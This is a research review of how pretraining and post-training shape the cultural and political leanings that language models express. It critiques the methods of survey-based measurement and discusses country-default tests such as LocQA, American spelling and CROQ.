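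They aren't always small. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, through supervised fine-tuning. They trained copies of each base model on one of two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and chatbots) or Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

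Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by one point and the supporting share by 15. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions about immigration, but about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, which explains the difference.

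The base models' starting positions are less certain than these changes. Bhatia and colleagues had base models continue a question followed by the word "Response:", and continuations that went off topic may well have counted as neutral. The comparison between the two datasets doesn't depend on this, because both copies started from the same base. Someone who saw only the finished models could have inferred two different "pretrained" attitudes to immigration, at least one of them wrong.

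Preference tuning did less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, and explain that the better and worse responses in the usual datasets take much the same stance, so the model can learn little about values from them. But "minimal" seems to understate the effect. With one common dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under one algorithm and 27 under another, both more than Alpaca had moved Llama on immigration. When the researchers built pairs in which one response supported immigration and the other opposed it, training with DPO to prefer the supportive responses raised support by 53 points. The effect of preference tuning on a model's values therefore depends a great deal on what the pairs contain.

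This helps explain the large changes that *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found during DPO. In Olmo 3, values related to safety rose in the ranking during SFT, then fell during DPO. When stages push a value in opposite directions, the finished model can end up near its base model on that value even if it moved far away in between. The study also found that training on a narrow subject can affect values unrelated to that subject. For example, fine-tuning an Olmo model on buggy code lowered some of its safety-related values.

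The studies show that post-training can substantially change the values a model expresses. They leave open whether it changes the cultural skew, because these measurements don't compare models with people in particular countries. A model can support immigration without resembling Swedes, and it can become more cautious without becoming more or less Western.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) addresses the question more directly. Its test describes a situation in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, and the model has to choose between them. For instance, a guest at dinner in India would like to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Psychologists associate an emphasis on personal choice with individualist societies, many of them Western, so the test is relevant to one part of the skew.

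Borah and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning moved Llama strongly towards allowing personal preferences and Qwen mildly in the same direction. It moved DeepSeek and especially Mistral, a French company's model, towards following custom. Judging the base models by their tuned versions would therefore exaggerate base Llama's individualism and understate base Mistral's. Borah and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect the companies' training goals, since Meta describes using human feedback to tune Llama for helpfulness and safety, while Mistral describes a simpler demonstration of fine-tuning. They acknowledge that these descriptions are too general to establish a cause.

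### The case for a pretraining origin

Post-training can move values in many directions, yet finished models keep ending up with roughly the same Western values. That is the best reason to suspect that the skew comes from something the models shared before post-training. Chinese and American companies employ different staff and work under different rules about political speech. If each company's post-training simply gave the model its own country's values, Chinese models should resemble Chinese people more than American models do, but they don't in the data from Liu and colleagues. The companies do all rely heavily on web text, much of it in English.

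Atari and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2023, with the slogan "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They noted that almost half the world's population had no internet access, and that people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to have written the text that companies collect. A Western lean in that text would therefore not be surprising, though how the make-up of web text affects a model's defaults is a large subject in itself.

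The results for OpenAI's models offer some support. According to Tao and colleagues, OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly, between text-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The earlier model already leaned towards self-expression values, so RLHF can't have created that lean, though instruction tuning could have. On the secular axis, however, GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular than its predecessor, and the average distance from the countries on the map rose from 2.39 to 3.35. Tao and colleagues suspect that human feedback caused this change. The two models may also differ in pretraining, and the older one answered under only one wording of the prompt instead of ten, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

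Durmus and colleagues report a similar result in a footnote. They varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Their raters were mostly North American, so one might have expected more RLHF to make the model more American. The finding deserves more attention, but it concerns one company's model, and the paper gives no figures for it. It also doesn't show what the earlier steps of post-training had already done.

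*Whose Norms?* also gives some reason to doubt that tuning pushes every model towards the West, since its results suggest that tuning pushes Llama and Mistral in opposite directions on individualism. This argument is weaker than it looks, because tuning could make a model more deferential to local customs while making its own answers about divorce more liberal.

Qi and colleagues tried to test the pretraining explanation statistically. No one outside OpenAI knows how much of GPT-3.5's training text came from each country, so they used three substitutes: the number of internet users, the share of the population online, and a rating of internet freedom. If training text explains the skew, the effect of a country being rich or Western should shrink once the analysis accounts for these substitutes. Only internet freedom explained a significant part of the effect, and most of the effect remained.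 Either the substitutes are poor or the skew has another cause, and the researchers suggest RLHF as a possibility. Internet freedom might also reflect RLHF, if companies recruit their raters in countries with a free internet.

### The alternative: shared post-training

Companies also share much of their post-training because researchers and developers reuse the same public datasets. Many of those datasets consist of text that other chatbots wrote. OpenAI's models, for example, wrote the responses in WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues warn that preference data that models both generate and score may produce a "monoculture" that leaves out much of the diversity of human values.

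In their own experiment, training on WildChat made both Llama, an American model, and Qwen, a Chinese one, more neutral, while training on Alpaca made both more supportive. The WildChat models learned their neutrality from the same set of chatbot transcripts, but a researcher who tested only the finished models might conclude that they had absorbed the same attitudes from the web. If Chinese companies train on the output of American assistants, some of the American skew in Chinese models could come from that output too.

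Companies may also converge without sharing any data. Most of them want an assistant that is polite to everyone and doesn't endorse discrimination. Training against sexist or hateful answers would move a model towards self-expression values, and so towards Northern Europe on the cultural map, even if nobody at the company intended that. This would fit the consistent lean towards self-expression in OpenAI's later models, but it fits less well with text-davinci-002, which had the same lean before RLHF.

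Some of the agreement may also come from asking the questions in English, which Tao and colleagues list as a possible cause of the bias, along with training text and developers' values. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, reports that Atari's team repeated their analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and the results hardly changed. Spanish is a weak test, though, because it is spoken in a WEIRD country and in Latin American countries that already score well. Liu and colleagues' improvement with Chinese prompts suggests that English accounts for some of the distance from China. In the MacAndrew interview, Atari attributes the skew to both training data and human feedback, whereas the 2023 paper emphasized training data.

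If the skew comes from pretraining, base models from different companies should already resemble the same few populations, and post-training should barely change how countries rank by similarity to them. If it comes from shared post-training, the base models should differ more from one another and become more alike as they are turned into assistants. It is quite possible that both contribute. The history of OpenAI's models faintly suggests that self-expression values come mostly from the pretraining text and secular values partly from human feedback. Testing these explanations requires giving the same survey questions to base models and the assistants built on them.

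## Whose survey answers do base models resemble?

The first systematic study, by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, compared base models with groups within the United States. The models' answers were closest to those of Americans with little education, low incomes and moderate politics. A year later, Ryan and colleagues compared whole countries and found that two other base models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans. These results are only weak evidence that the Western skew of chatbots comes from post-training, because a model that guesses at random could produce much the same results, and there is good evidence that base models answer multiple-choice surveys almost at random.

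### Groups of Americans

Santurkar's base models were OpenAI's ada (350 million parameters) and davinci (175 billion), and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The prompts gave no hint about who was answering. These are some of the Wasserstein scores for ada and for text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model tuned on human feedback:

| Group | ada (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.835 | 0.684 |
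| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |

The order of the education and income groups reverses between the two models, and the other base models had the same order as ada. Santurkar and colleagues also describe the base models as close to Protestants and Roman Catholics, although ada matched people whose religion was "nothing in particular" just as well (0.824, compared with 0.823 for Catholics).

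The tuned model, text-davinci-003, was a worse match for every group. It typically gave over 99% of its probability to a single answer, whereas people in any group disagree with each other. Although postgraduates were the group it resembled most, the base model ada resembled them more closely.

Post-training also may not have caused the reversal. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a tuned model of the same size as davinci, resembled people who hadn't finished high school (0.714) about as much as it resembled postgraduates (0.712). The order reversed only with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a different model, code-davinci-002.

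Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble the same groups because they all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitate similar writers. This explanation is hard to believe for education, because people who left school early are unlikely to have written most of the web and even less likely to have written most of the books and articles that companies add to the training data.

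### Seven countries

Ryan and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, along with four assistants that Meta and other developers had built on them. For each model, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon similarity between its answers to 245 questions and the answers from seven countries. They then subtracted the score for every other country from the score for the United States.

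Base Llama 2 agreed with survey answers from Nigeria 2.5 percentage points more than with those from the United States. Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant version, agreed with the United States 3.5 points more than with Nigeria. The United States' lead over Jordan also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and its lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The gaps between the United States and Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little. Base Mistral also agreed more with Nigeria than with the United States, while all the assistants agreed more with the United States.

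Base Llama 2 was already slightly closer to the United States than to Jordan or China, so the Nigerian result is not part of a wider non-Western pattern. If the model had absorbed traditional religious values, one would expect it to resemble Jordanians as well. For example, 69% of Nigerians and 86% of Jordanians call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 16% of Americans.

The four assistants also don't provide independent evidence about post-training, because GPT-4 provided the preference judgments for three of them and some of their fine-tuning datasets overlapped. Ryan and colleagues therefore added two models pretrained and tuned by Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and 01.AI's Yi. After tuning, these models' answers either moved away from those of Jordan, China and Nigeria relative to those of the United States, or stayed about where they were. This makes it less likely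 that the shift depends on Western developers, though Chinese developers may also have used text from American assistants.

### Politically neutral base models

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests, including the Political Compass, to 24 assistants and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most of the tests placed the assistants left of centre, while the base models scored close to the centre. The base models' scores look like evidence that pretraining leaves a model politically neutral.

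However, the base models' scores were also "mostly indistinguishable" from those produced by picking answers at random. The models replied in words, and GPT-3.5 then tried to match each reply to one of the permitted answers. It failed for 42% of the base models' replies, compared with 11% of the assistants'. Rozado checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-3.5's classification of the base models' replies only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the assistants. He calls the base-model results inconclusive.

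Rozado points out that a score near the centre can come from moderate views on everything or from strong views on both sides that cancel out. He thinks the base models' scores came from strong, contradictory answers that cancelled out. A base model can also score near the centre without having any views.

### Answering by letter

The main challenge to the survey results comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, in which Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner surveyed 43 models. They first asked the models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey. The questions covered subjects such as sex, education, health insurance and income. They then compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

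They measured how evenly answers were spread with normalized entropy. For N options it is

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a) / log N

The entropy H is 1 if all the options are equally likely and 0 if one option gets all the probability. Among people, it varies a lot from question to question. It is close to 1 for a question about the respondent's sex, because the answers split almost evenly, and much lower for a question about whether the respondent has given birth in the past year, because most people answer "No". Each base model's entropy was about the same on every question and depended mostly on the model's size, with larger models spreading their answers more evenly.

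Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the option letters more than to the answers. To test this, they put the answers to each question in every possible order, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They capped the number of orders at 5,000 for long lists and, because of the cost, at 50 for OpenAI's models. A model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often overall. All the models favoured A, and this bias was very strong in those with up to a few billion parameters.

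When small models chose "A", they may simply have been continuing the text with a word that often begins English sentences. In a further experiment, the researchers relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, and small models favoured "I" instead.

Averaging over every order of the answer choices removes the effect of the letters, because each answer is paired with each letter equally often. After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Their answers were closer to random guessing than to the answers of the US population or of any state.

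The census questions are a poor test of values, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 3,800 questions from the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Again, every model's answers were closer to an even split among the options than to the answers of any American group or any country. The researchers left OpenAI's models out of this part to save money, so the results don't directly test ada or davinci.

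### How a guesser comes to resemble someone

A model that gives each of four answers a probability of 25% has a similarity score of 0.95 with a group whose answers split 30/25/25/20, and 0.65 with a group whose answers split 70/20/5/5. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the model shares the first group's values, even though it favors no answer.

Real groups and their scores both differ less than this. Guessing equally among four options scores 0.80 with a group that splits 45/30/15/10 and 0.84 with one that splits 42/28/17/13. These nearly match ada's scores with postgraduates and with people who didn't finish high school, respectively, so a difference of two or three percentage points on each option is enough to produce the whole education gap in ada's scores.

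Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better models matched it. Among the income, ideology and religion groups in OpinionQA, people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers, and Santurkar's team had found these same groups closest to the base models. Among the age and marital groups, people over 65 and widowed people had the least even answers, and all of Santurkar's models matched them poorly. It is unlikely that the models happen to share the values of whichever group has the most even answers in each category.

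Studies that compare average answers have a similar problem, because a model that picks every answer equally often will average out at the midpoint of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every cultural dimension. A country with moderate averages will look well represented even if the model has learned nothing about it. The researchers concluded that measuring the distance to a country's real values was not enough, so they designed a score that accounts for the models' tendency towards the global average.

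### Does this explain the education result?

People with little education often have low incomes, so their survey answers are probably fairly flat too, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not report which education group has the flattest answers.

The "Refused" option, which Santurkar's team left out of the scores, offers another clue. About 1.5% of people chose it. An equal guesser with four ordinary answers and "Refused" would choose it 20% of the time. This is how Santurkar and colleagues' nine models compare:

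| Model | Stage | Did not finish high school | Postgraduate | Probability of "Refused" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | Base | 0.827 | 0.788 | 21.2% |
| ada | Base | 0.835 | 0.800 | 17.1% |
| davinci | Base | 0.801 | 0.775 | 13.7% |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.828 | 0.794 | 13.2% |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.710 | 0.695 | 16.4% |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.812 | 0.789 | 13.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.750 | 0.766 | 3.8% |
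| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.684 | 0.716 | 2.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.714 | 0.712 | 1.8% |

A base model that picks "Refused" ten times as often as people do is much more likely to be spreading its probability over the answer letters, largely regardless of what they stand for, than to be expressing reticence. The six models that gave "Refused" more than 13% of their probability all matched people who hadn't finished high school better than postgraduates, by 0.015 to 0.039. The three that gave it less than 4% either showed no clear difference or matched postgraduates better.

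Two of those six models had been tuned, so the resemblance to less educated people seems to be associated with guessing rather than with being a base model. Nine models from two companies are too few to prove this, but the pattern fits guessing better than it fits the idea that base models learned the opinions of people who left school early.

### Does it explain the Nigerian result?

The evidence here is less direct. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested Llama 2 among other models, and their conclusions held for several other prompt wordings, including one nearly identical to the wording Ryan and colleagues used. So there is good reason to think that base Llama 2 was largely guessing when its answers appeared to match those of Nigerians.

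Guessing would favour Nigeria over the United States, though, only if Nigerians' answers were more evenly spread across the options than Americans', on average over the 245 questions. Neither paper reports whether they are. On the alcohol question, the only one for which Ryan and colleagues print all seven countries' answers, Americans' answers are more evenly spread than Nigerians'. Equal guessing would score 0.90 with the United States on that question, 0.83 with Nigeria and 0.70 with Jordan. One question is weak evidence about an average, but the explanation still needs checking. Anyone could do this without running a language model, by scoring equal guessing against each country's public survey data on the same 245 questions.

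The letters might also have favoured Nigeria if the model tended to choose A. On many survey scales the first answer is an emphatic one, such as "Very important". If Nigerians give such answers more often than Americans do, a bias towards A would look like agreement with Nigerians. Ryan and colleagues don't report reordering the options to check for this.

The 2.5-point lead is weak evidence that Llama 2 learned Nigerian values. The lead is small and comes from a single prompt format, and nothing known about the training text gives a reason to expect it.

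### Do the original results have a defence?

Santurkar and colleagues checked whether the order of the answer options mattered by shuffling them once for each question and repeating the whole analysis. The scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the groups stayed the same. With shuffled options, ada scored 0.825 with people who hadn't finished high school and 0.789 with postgraduates, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.664 and 0.703 with the same groups.

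Getting the same result after shuffling the answer options doesn't support the claim about ada, because a model that gives every answer the same probability gets the same score in any order. The check is more useful for text-davinci-003. If that model had only been choosing answers by their letter, shuffling would have scattered its answers at random. It still matched postgraduates more closely after shuffling, so the match probably reflects the content of the answers.

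Making base models larger helps only a little. The preference for whichever option comes first weakens as models grow, but the letter bias remains, and the adjusted answers were flat even for the largest base models, with up to 175 billion parameters. Before the adjustment for order, every model's match with American groups tracked how flat the groups' answers were, except for Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, all of which had been tuned.

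Recent base models might do better for a different reason, because question-and-answer data in stages such as Olmo 3's midtraining could teach them to treat lettered options as answers. The critique covers models up to Llama 3, from 2024, and there is little newer evidence:

- *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' political leanings with both opinion surveys and pretraining text, which is close to the comparison one would want. But all its models had been through post-training. The authors justify this with earlier research that found only a relatively small shift from post-training.
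- Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, gave World Values Survey questions to recent models from the United States, Poland and China. They found that none matched its home country best. However, they described the respondent in a system prompt, an instruction format meant for assistants, so their results don't tell us about base models. They also cite the critique by Dominguez-Olmedo's team as showing that models match the majority's answer, which is nearly the reverse of what it found.

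### Tests without option letters

Letter bias can't affect a test that has no letters. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had base models and assistants write freely about American politics and then measured the lean of the text in three ways:

- He counted two-word phrases that one party's members of Congress use much more than the other's, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. As a check, he applied the method to a million news articles, where the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias.
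- GPT-4o mini classified the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- GPT-4o mini also rated how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

The base models leaned mildly to the left by all three measures, much less than the assistants did. They again scored near the centre on conventional political tests. Rozado suggests that incoherent replies may have added too much noise for these tests to detect a mild lean.

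Rozado also warns that the mild lean may be an artefact of incoherent text. But random noise would normally pull a result towards the centre, so it could more easily explain why the lean is small than why it exists. Other errors could create a lean. Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English, as Rozado acknowledges. GPT-4o mini, which did the other two measurements, is an assistant and may have leanings of its own. All three methods also use the same generated text, so they are not fully independent.

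If the lean is real, it conflicts with the multiple-choice results, in which ada's answers matched those of very conservative people better than those of very liberal people. That is another reason to distrust ada's apparent conservatism. A real lean would also suggest that part of the assistants' left lean existed before post-training. Rozado studied American politics, so his results don't show which country's people base models most resemble.

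Small base models can give poor answers about values even when they don't have to choose a letter. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities of sentences such as "In {country}, {topic} is ethical" and the same sentence with "unethical", then correlated the differences with World Values Survey answers on 19 subjects, including divorce and tax evasion. The correlation was 0.21 for the smallest GPT-2, a base model, but only 0.007 for the largest GPT-2 tested and −0.16 for OPT-350M, another small base model. Because the sentences name a country, this tests how well the models can reproduce different countries' values, not which values they express by default.

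### Are the assistants' answers more reliable?

A claim that tuning made a model more American also depends on the tuned model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for the answer in words instead of as a number, neither of which changes the meaning of the question.

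The average answers of the 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher could find that a model is closer to one country or another depending on the format.

Results were also unstable in an indirect test, where Khan and colleagues had the models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural style, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first significantly changed its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

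Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier study in which GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o again showed a ranking when they made it choose between countries, but when they added "No preference" as an option, it chose that in every comparison. A forced choice can make a very slight tendency look like a strong opinion. Most of the surveys that researchers give to base models also force a choice.

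They also tested whether agreement on some issues predicts agreement on others. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on a few of six cultural dimensions and compared these groups with the ones they got from all six. The match was close to chance, both for the models' answers and for people's. So even a reliable finding that a model agrees with Nigerians about politics and foreign affairs would not show that it agrees with them about family or religion.

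Assistants may still have stable leanings despite these results. Khan and colleagues say that their work shouldn't be taken to show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. Rozado had already responded to a similar criticism, which compared political tests of language models to a spinning arrow. He replied that the results leaned in a similar direction across models, tests and repeated attempts, even though he randomly varied the text around the questions. The typical variation between attempts was 6.7% of the score for the assistants and 18.3% for the base models.

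Both sides can be right, because a broad left-of-centre lean may be strong enough to show up in most formats, while a difference of a few points between two countries may depend on how the options are presented.

### What survives

The claim that base models share the values of Nigerians or of less educated Americans does not survive. The claim that assistants lean towards educated, liberal and Western opinion holds up better, although part of the measured change from base model to assistant may have nothing to do with values. Suppose that tuning turns a guesser into a model that is certain of one answer. These are its scores with the two groups from the earlier example:

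| Model | Group split 30/25/25/20 | Group split 70/20/5/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal guessing | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Certain of the first answer | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Certain of the last answer | 0.45 | 0.15 |

If the tuned model puts all its probability on the first answer, it goes from being closer to the first group to being closer to the second, even though it never shared the first group's views. The change is still informative about the tuned model, because it happens only if the model puts its probability on the answer that the second group favours. If the model had put all its probability on the last answer, it would still be closer to the first group.

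The tuned models that Ryan and colleagues tested moved towards American answers relative to Nigerian, Jordanian and Chinese ones, which is still evidence that they ended up closer to American opinion. But some of Llama 2's six-point swing from Nigeria to the United States may have come from the model no longer guessing, so the swing doesn't measure how much Western influence post-training added.

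Flat answers also don't show that a base model is neutral. Averaging over the order of the options removes letter bias, but it also hides real preferences. Suppose a model would choose "Yes" over "No" by two to one without letters, and that labeling an answer A multiplies its odds by nine. The model then chooses "Yes" 95% of the time when "Yes" is A, but only 18% of the time when "No" is A. The average is 56%, which looks almost neutral, although the underlying preference is 67%. With more letter bias, the average would be even closer to 50%.

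The score also excludes everything a base model might have written other than an answer letter, so the model could have a considerable Western lean that a multiple-choice survey would barely detect.

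## What does a base model assume when no country is named?

The correct answer to "What is the emergency number?" depends on the country. People often don't name it, since a caller in Madrid has no need to add "in Spain", and documents on the web often omit it too. A model that continues the question therefore has to assume one. If it writes "911", it has presumably given most weight to authors in the United States or another country that uses that number. A question like this reveals the model's default without asking for an opinion, and a researcher can check the answer against a list.

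Tests of this kind suggest that base models already lean towards the United States, and that post-training often strengthens this tendency. The tests avoid the problem with answer letters that spoils multiple-choice surveys, but they cover facts, spelling and the choice of examples more than values.

### Scoring an assumption

The 44 location-dependent questions of Mor-Lan and colleagues, introduced earlier, form a dataset called LocQA. Its 2,156 entries cover subjects from the shape of a stop sign to the number of seats in parliament. The translators had to keep each question ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have identified the country as Israel.

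The US-bias score compares two shares within one language:

US bias = share of replies that contain the American answer − share of reference answers that match the American one

Subtracting the second share accounts for cases where the American answer is also correct locally. If 45% of a model's replies in Portuguese contain the American answer, and that answer is also correct for 20% of the Brazilian and Portuguese entries, the score is 0.25. A model's overall score is the average over the 11 languages other than English. A reply counts in full if it gives the American answer anywhere as a valid option, even in a list of five countries.

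The regional-bias score shows which places a model favours among those that share a language. For a place c it is

regional bias(c) = c's share of the matches in the model's replies / c's share of the matches in the reference answers

A score of 1 means the place gets an equal share. Suppose Brazil and Portugal have different answers to 40 questions, and a model gives Brazil's answer 30 times and Portugal's 10 times. Brazil scores 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and Portugal scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The model's overall score is the average distance from 1, which here is 0.5.

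An equal share for each country is a debatable ideal. Someone who asks a question in French is much more likely to live in France than in Haiti, so a model with no other information might reasonably favour France. In LocQA, a place's score rose with the number of people who speak the language there (r = 0.64), but only by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. Small countries therefore got less than an equal share, but more than they would have if shares were proportional to the number of speakers.

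### How often the American answer appears

Across all 32 models, 50% of replies contained the American answer, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. Scores ranged from about 0 for the United Arab Emirates' Falcon 3 to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. These figures almost certainly describe assistants, because the study's breakdown by subject covers only tuned models and averages to the same 50% and 26%.

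In many of these replies, the model did not assume an American setting. Most often, in 17.5% of replies, it gave the correct local answer and added the American one. For example, an assistant asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model gave an answer that is correct in the United States and in some other places where the language is spoken, such as "911" in Spanish, which is the emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% of replies gave the American answer instead of the local one, such as the date of the American constitution when a model was asked in French about the signing of "the constitution".

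The score also varied by subject: it was 0.30 for questions about the state and country, such as the currency or the national anthem, but only 0.05 for questions about law. Two of the three law questions have yes-or-no answers (whether jaywalking can lead to a fine and whether pepper spray is illegal), so the American answer was correct 54% of the time anyway, which made bias harder to detect. The low figure therefore doesn't show that models know foreign legal systems well.

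### From base model to assistant

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open base models with their tuned versions, using the three neutral example questions described earlier. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US-bias score than the base model. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones both before and after tuning. Tuning usually reduced regional bias, so the tuned models divided their answers more equally among the countries that share a language.

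Both changes could occur because assistants tend to list several answers where a base model gives only one. An assistant that answered every question in Portuguese with the Brazilian, Portuguese and American answers would get a perfect regional score and the highest possible US-bias score without ever assuming that the user was American.

The data fit this explanation. Tuning raised the number of valid answers per question in every model, and this increase correlated with the increase in US bias (r = 0.95). The increase in valid answers correlated more weakly with the fall in regional bias (r = 0.47), and that correlation was not statistically significant. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuned models cover more places as a form of helpfulness, and that the added place is repeatedly the United States.

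The counts don't fully support that conclusion, because part of the 0.95 seems to come from the scoring method. LocQA has only one place each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese, so in those languages the scorer looks only for the local answer and the American one. If an assistant replies in Japanese with the emergency numbers of Japan, France and the United States, the French number doesn't count. An extra answer can therefore hardly raise the number of valid answers without also raising US bias, and the counts can't show whether assistants add French answers as often as American ones. Scoring only the first answer in each reply would be fairer.

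Larger models may also show more US bias partly because they are more likely to give a recognisable answer at all. Among the assistants, US bias correlated at 0.80 with the share of replies that contained any recognisable answer. A small base model that often writes something irrelevant will rarely name the American answer, or any other.

Model size had a different effect when models could give only one answer. Veselovsky and colleagues had models choose between an American and a local option, such as two first names, and averaged over both orders of the options. The gap between stating the user's country and only implying it through the language was 37 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant and 20 for the 70-billion one. Gemma 2 showed a similar difference between sizes. Larger assistants were apparently better at inferring the country from the language in this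 test, which supports the suspicion that lists inflate their scores in LocQA.

The default was also easy to change. When the researchers put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, most of the gap disappeared. If the model is seen as a mixture of personas, one word was enough to give local personas more weight, so the model must already have had the local knowledge.

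### American spelling

Evidence from spelling and vocabulary avoids the problem of lists. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared pairs of sentences that were identical except for one American or British form. For each model they calculated

extra cost = loss per token of the British version − loss per token of the American version

The loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so a positive result means the model assigns the British version a lower probability. The researchers kept only pairs whose versions had the same number of tokens, because British forms often split into more tokens.

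The comparison covered five base models and their post-trained versions, from the Gemma, Ministral, Llama, StableLM and Falcon3 families. The British version of the text was harder to predict for all ten models, including the base version of StableLM, which comes from a British company. This is some of the clearest evidence of an American default before post-training, because the test requires no instructions, answer options or second model to interpret a reply.

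The gap was larger after post-training in all five families, though Nayeem and Rafiei note that only a controlled experiment could show that post-training caused the increase. Even if it did, the models may not have become meaningfully more American. Tuned models generally give more extreme probabilities than base models, which would widen the gap between any two wordings. Testing pairs of wordings that have nothing to do with countries would show how much of the increase is specific to American English.

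### Which country comes to mind?

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) told models to choose a country themselves. Their dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), has 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, on subjects from folklore to trade. One is "What values shape family life?", followed by a blank for the place and an instruction to fill it in and be brief. GPT-4o mini then recorded which places each reply mentioned. The test measures salience, meaning how readily a country comes up as an example.

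The researchers compared training stages only in English, testing eight base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral families alongside their tuned versions. On average, the base models named fewer places than the tuned ones (116 versus 149) but spread their mentions more evenly. Normalized entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread, averaged 0.73 in the base models and 0.65 in the tuned ones.

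Versions of three OLMo models from partway through post-training show when the change happened. In OLMo-2-7B, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 during supervised fine-tuning and then barely changed, ending at 0.64 in the finished assistant. The other two models also had their largest drop during supervised fine-tuning. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that concentration on a few countries starts with fine-tuning, not pretraining. They describe the fall in entropy as universal, although entropy rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71.

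The normalization appears to divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of places a model named, so a model that starts to mention fifty more countries once each will usually look less even. Raising the number of places to the power of the normalized entropy undoes this, giving the number of equally mentioned places that would have the same entropy. For base OLMo-2-7B, that is 102^0.84, or about 49.

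| Model | Places named, base → tuned | Normalized entropy, base → tuned | Equivalent number of equally common places |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 102 → 158 | 0.84 → 0.64 | 49 → 26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 43 → 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 39 → 24 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 114 → 124 | 0.74 → 0.64 | 33 → 22 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 27 → 18 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 88 → 161 | 0.77 → 0.71 | 31 → 37 |
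| Gemma 2 27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 29 → 40 |
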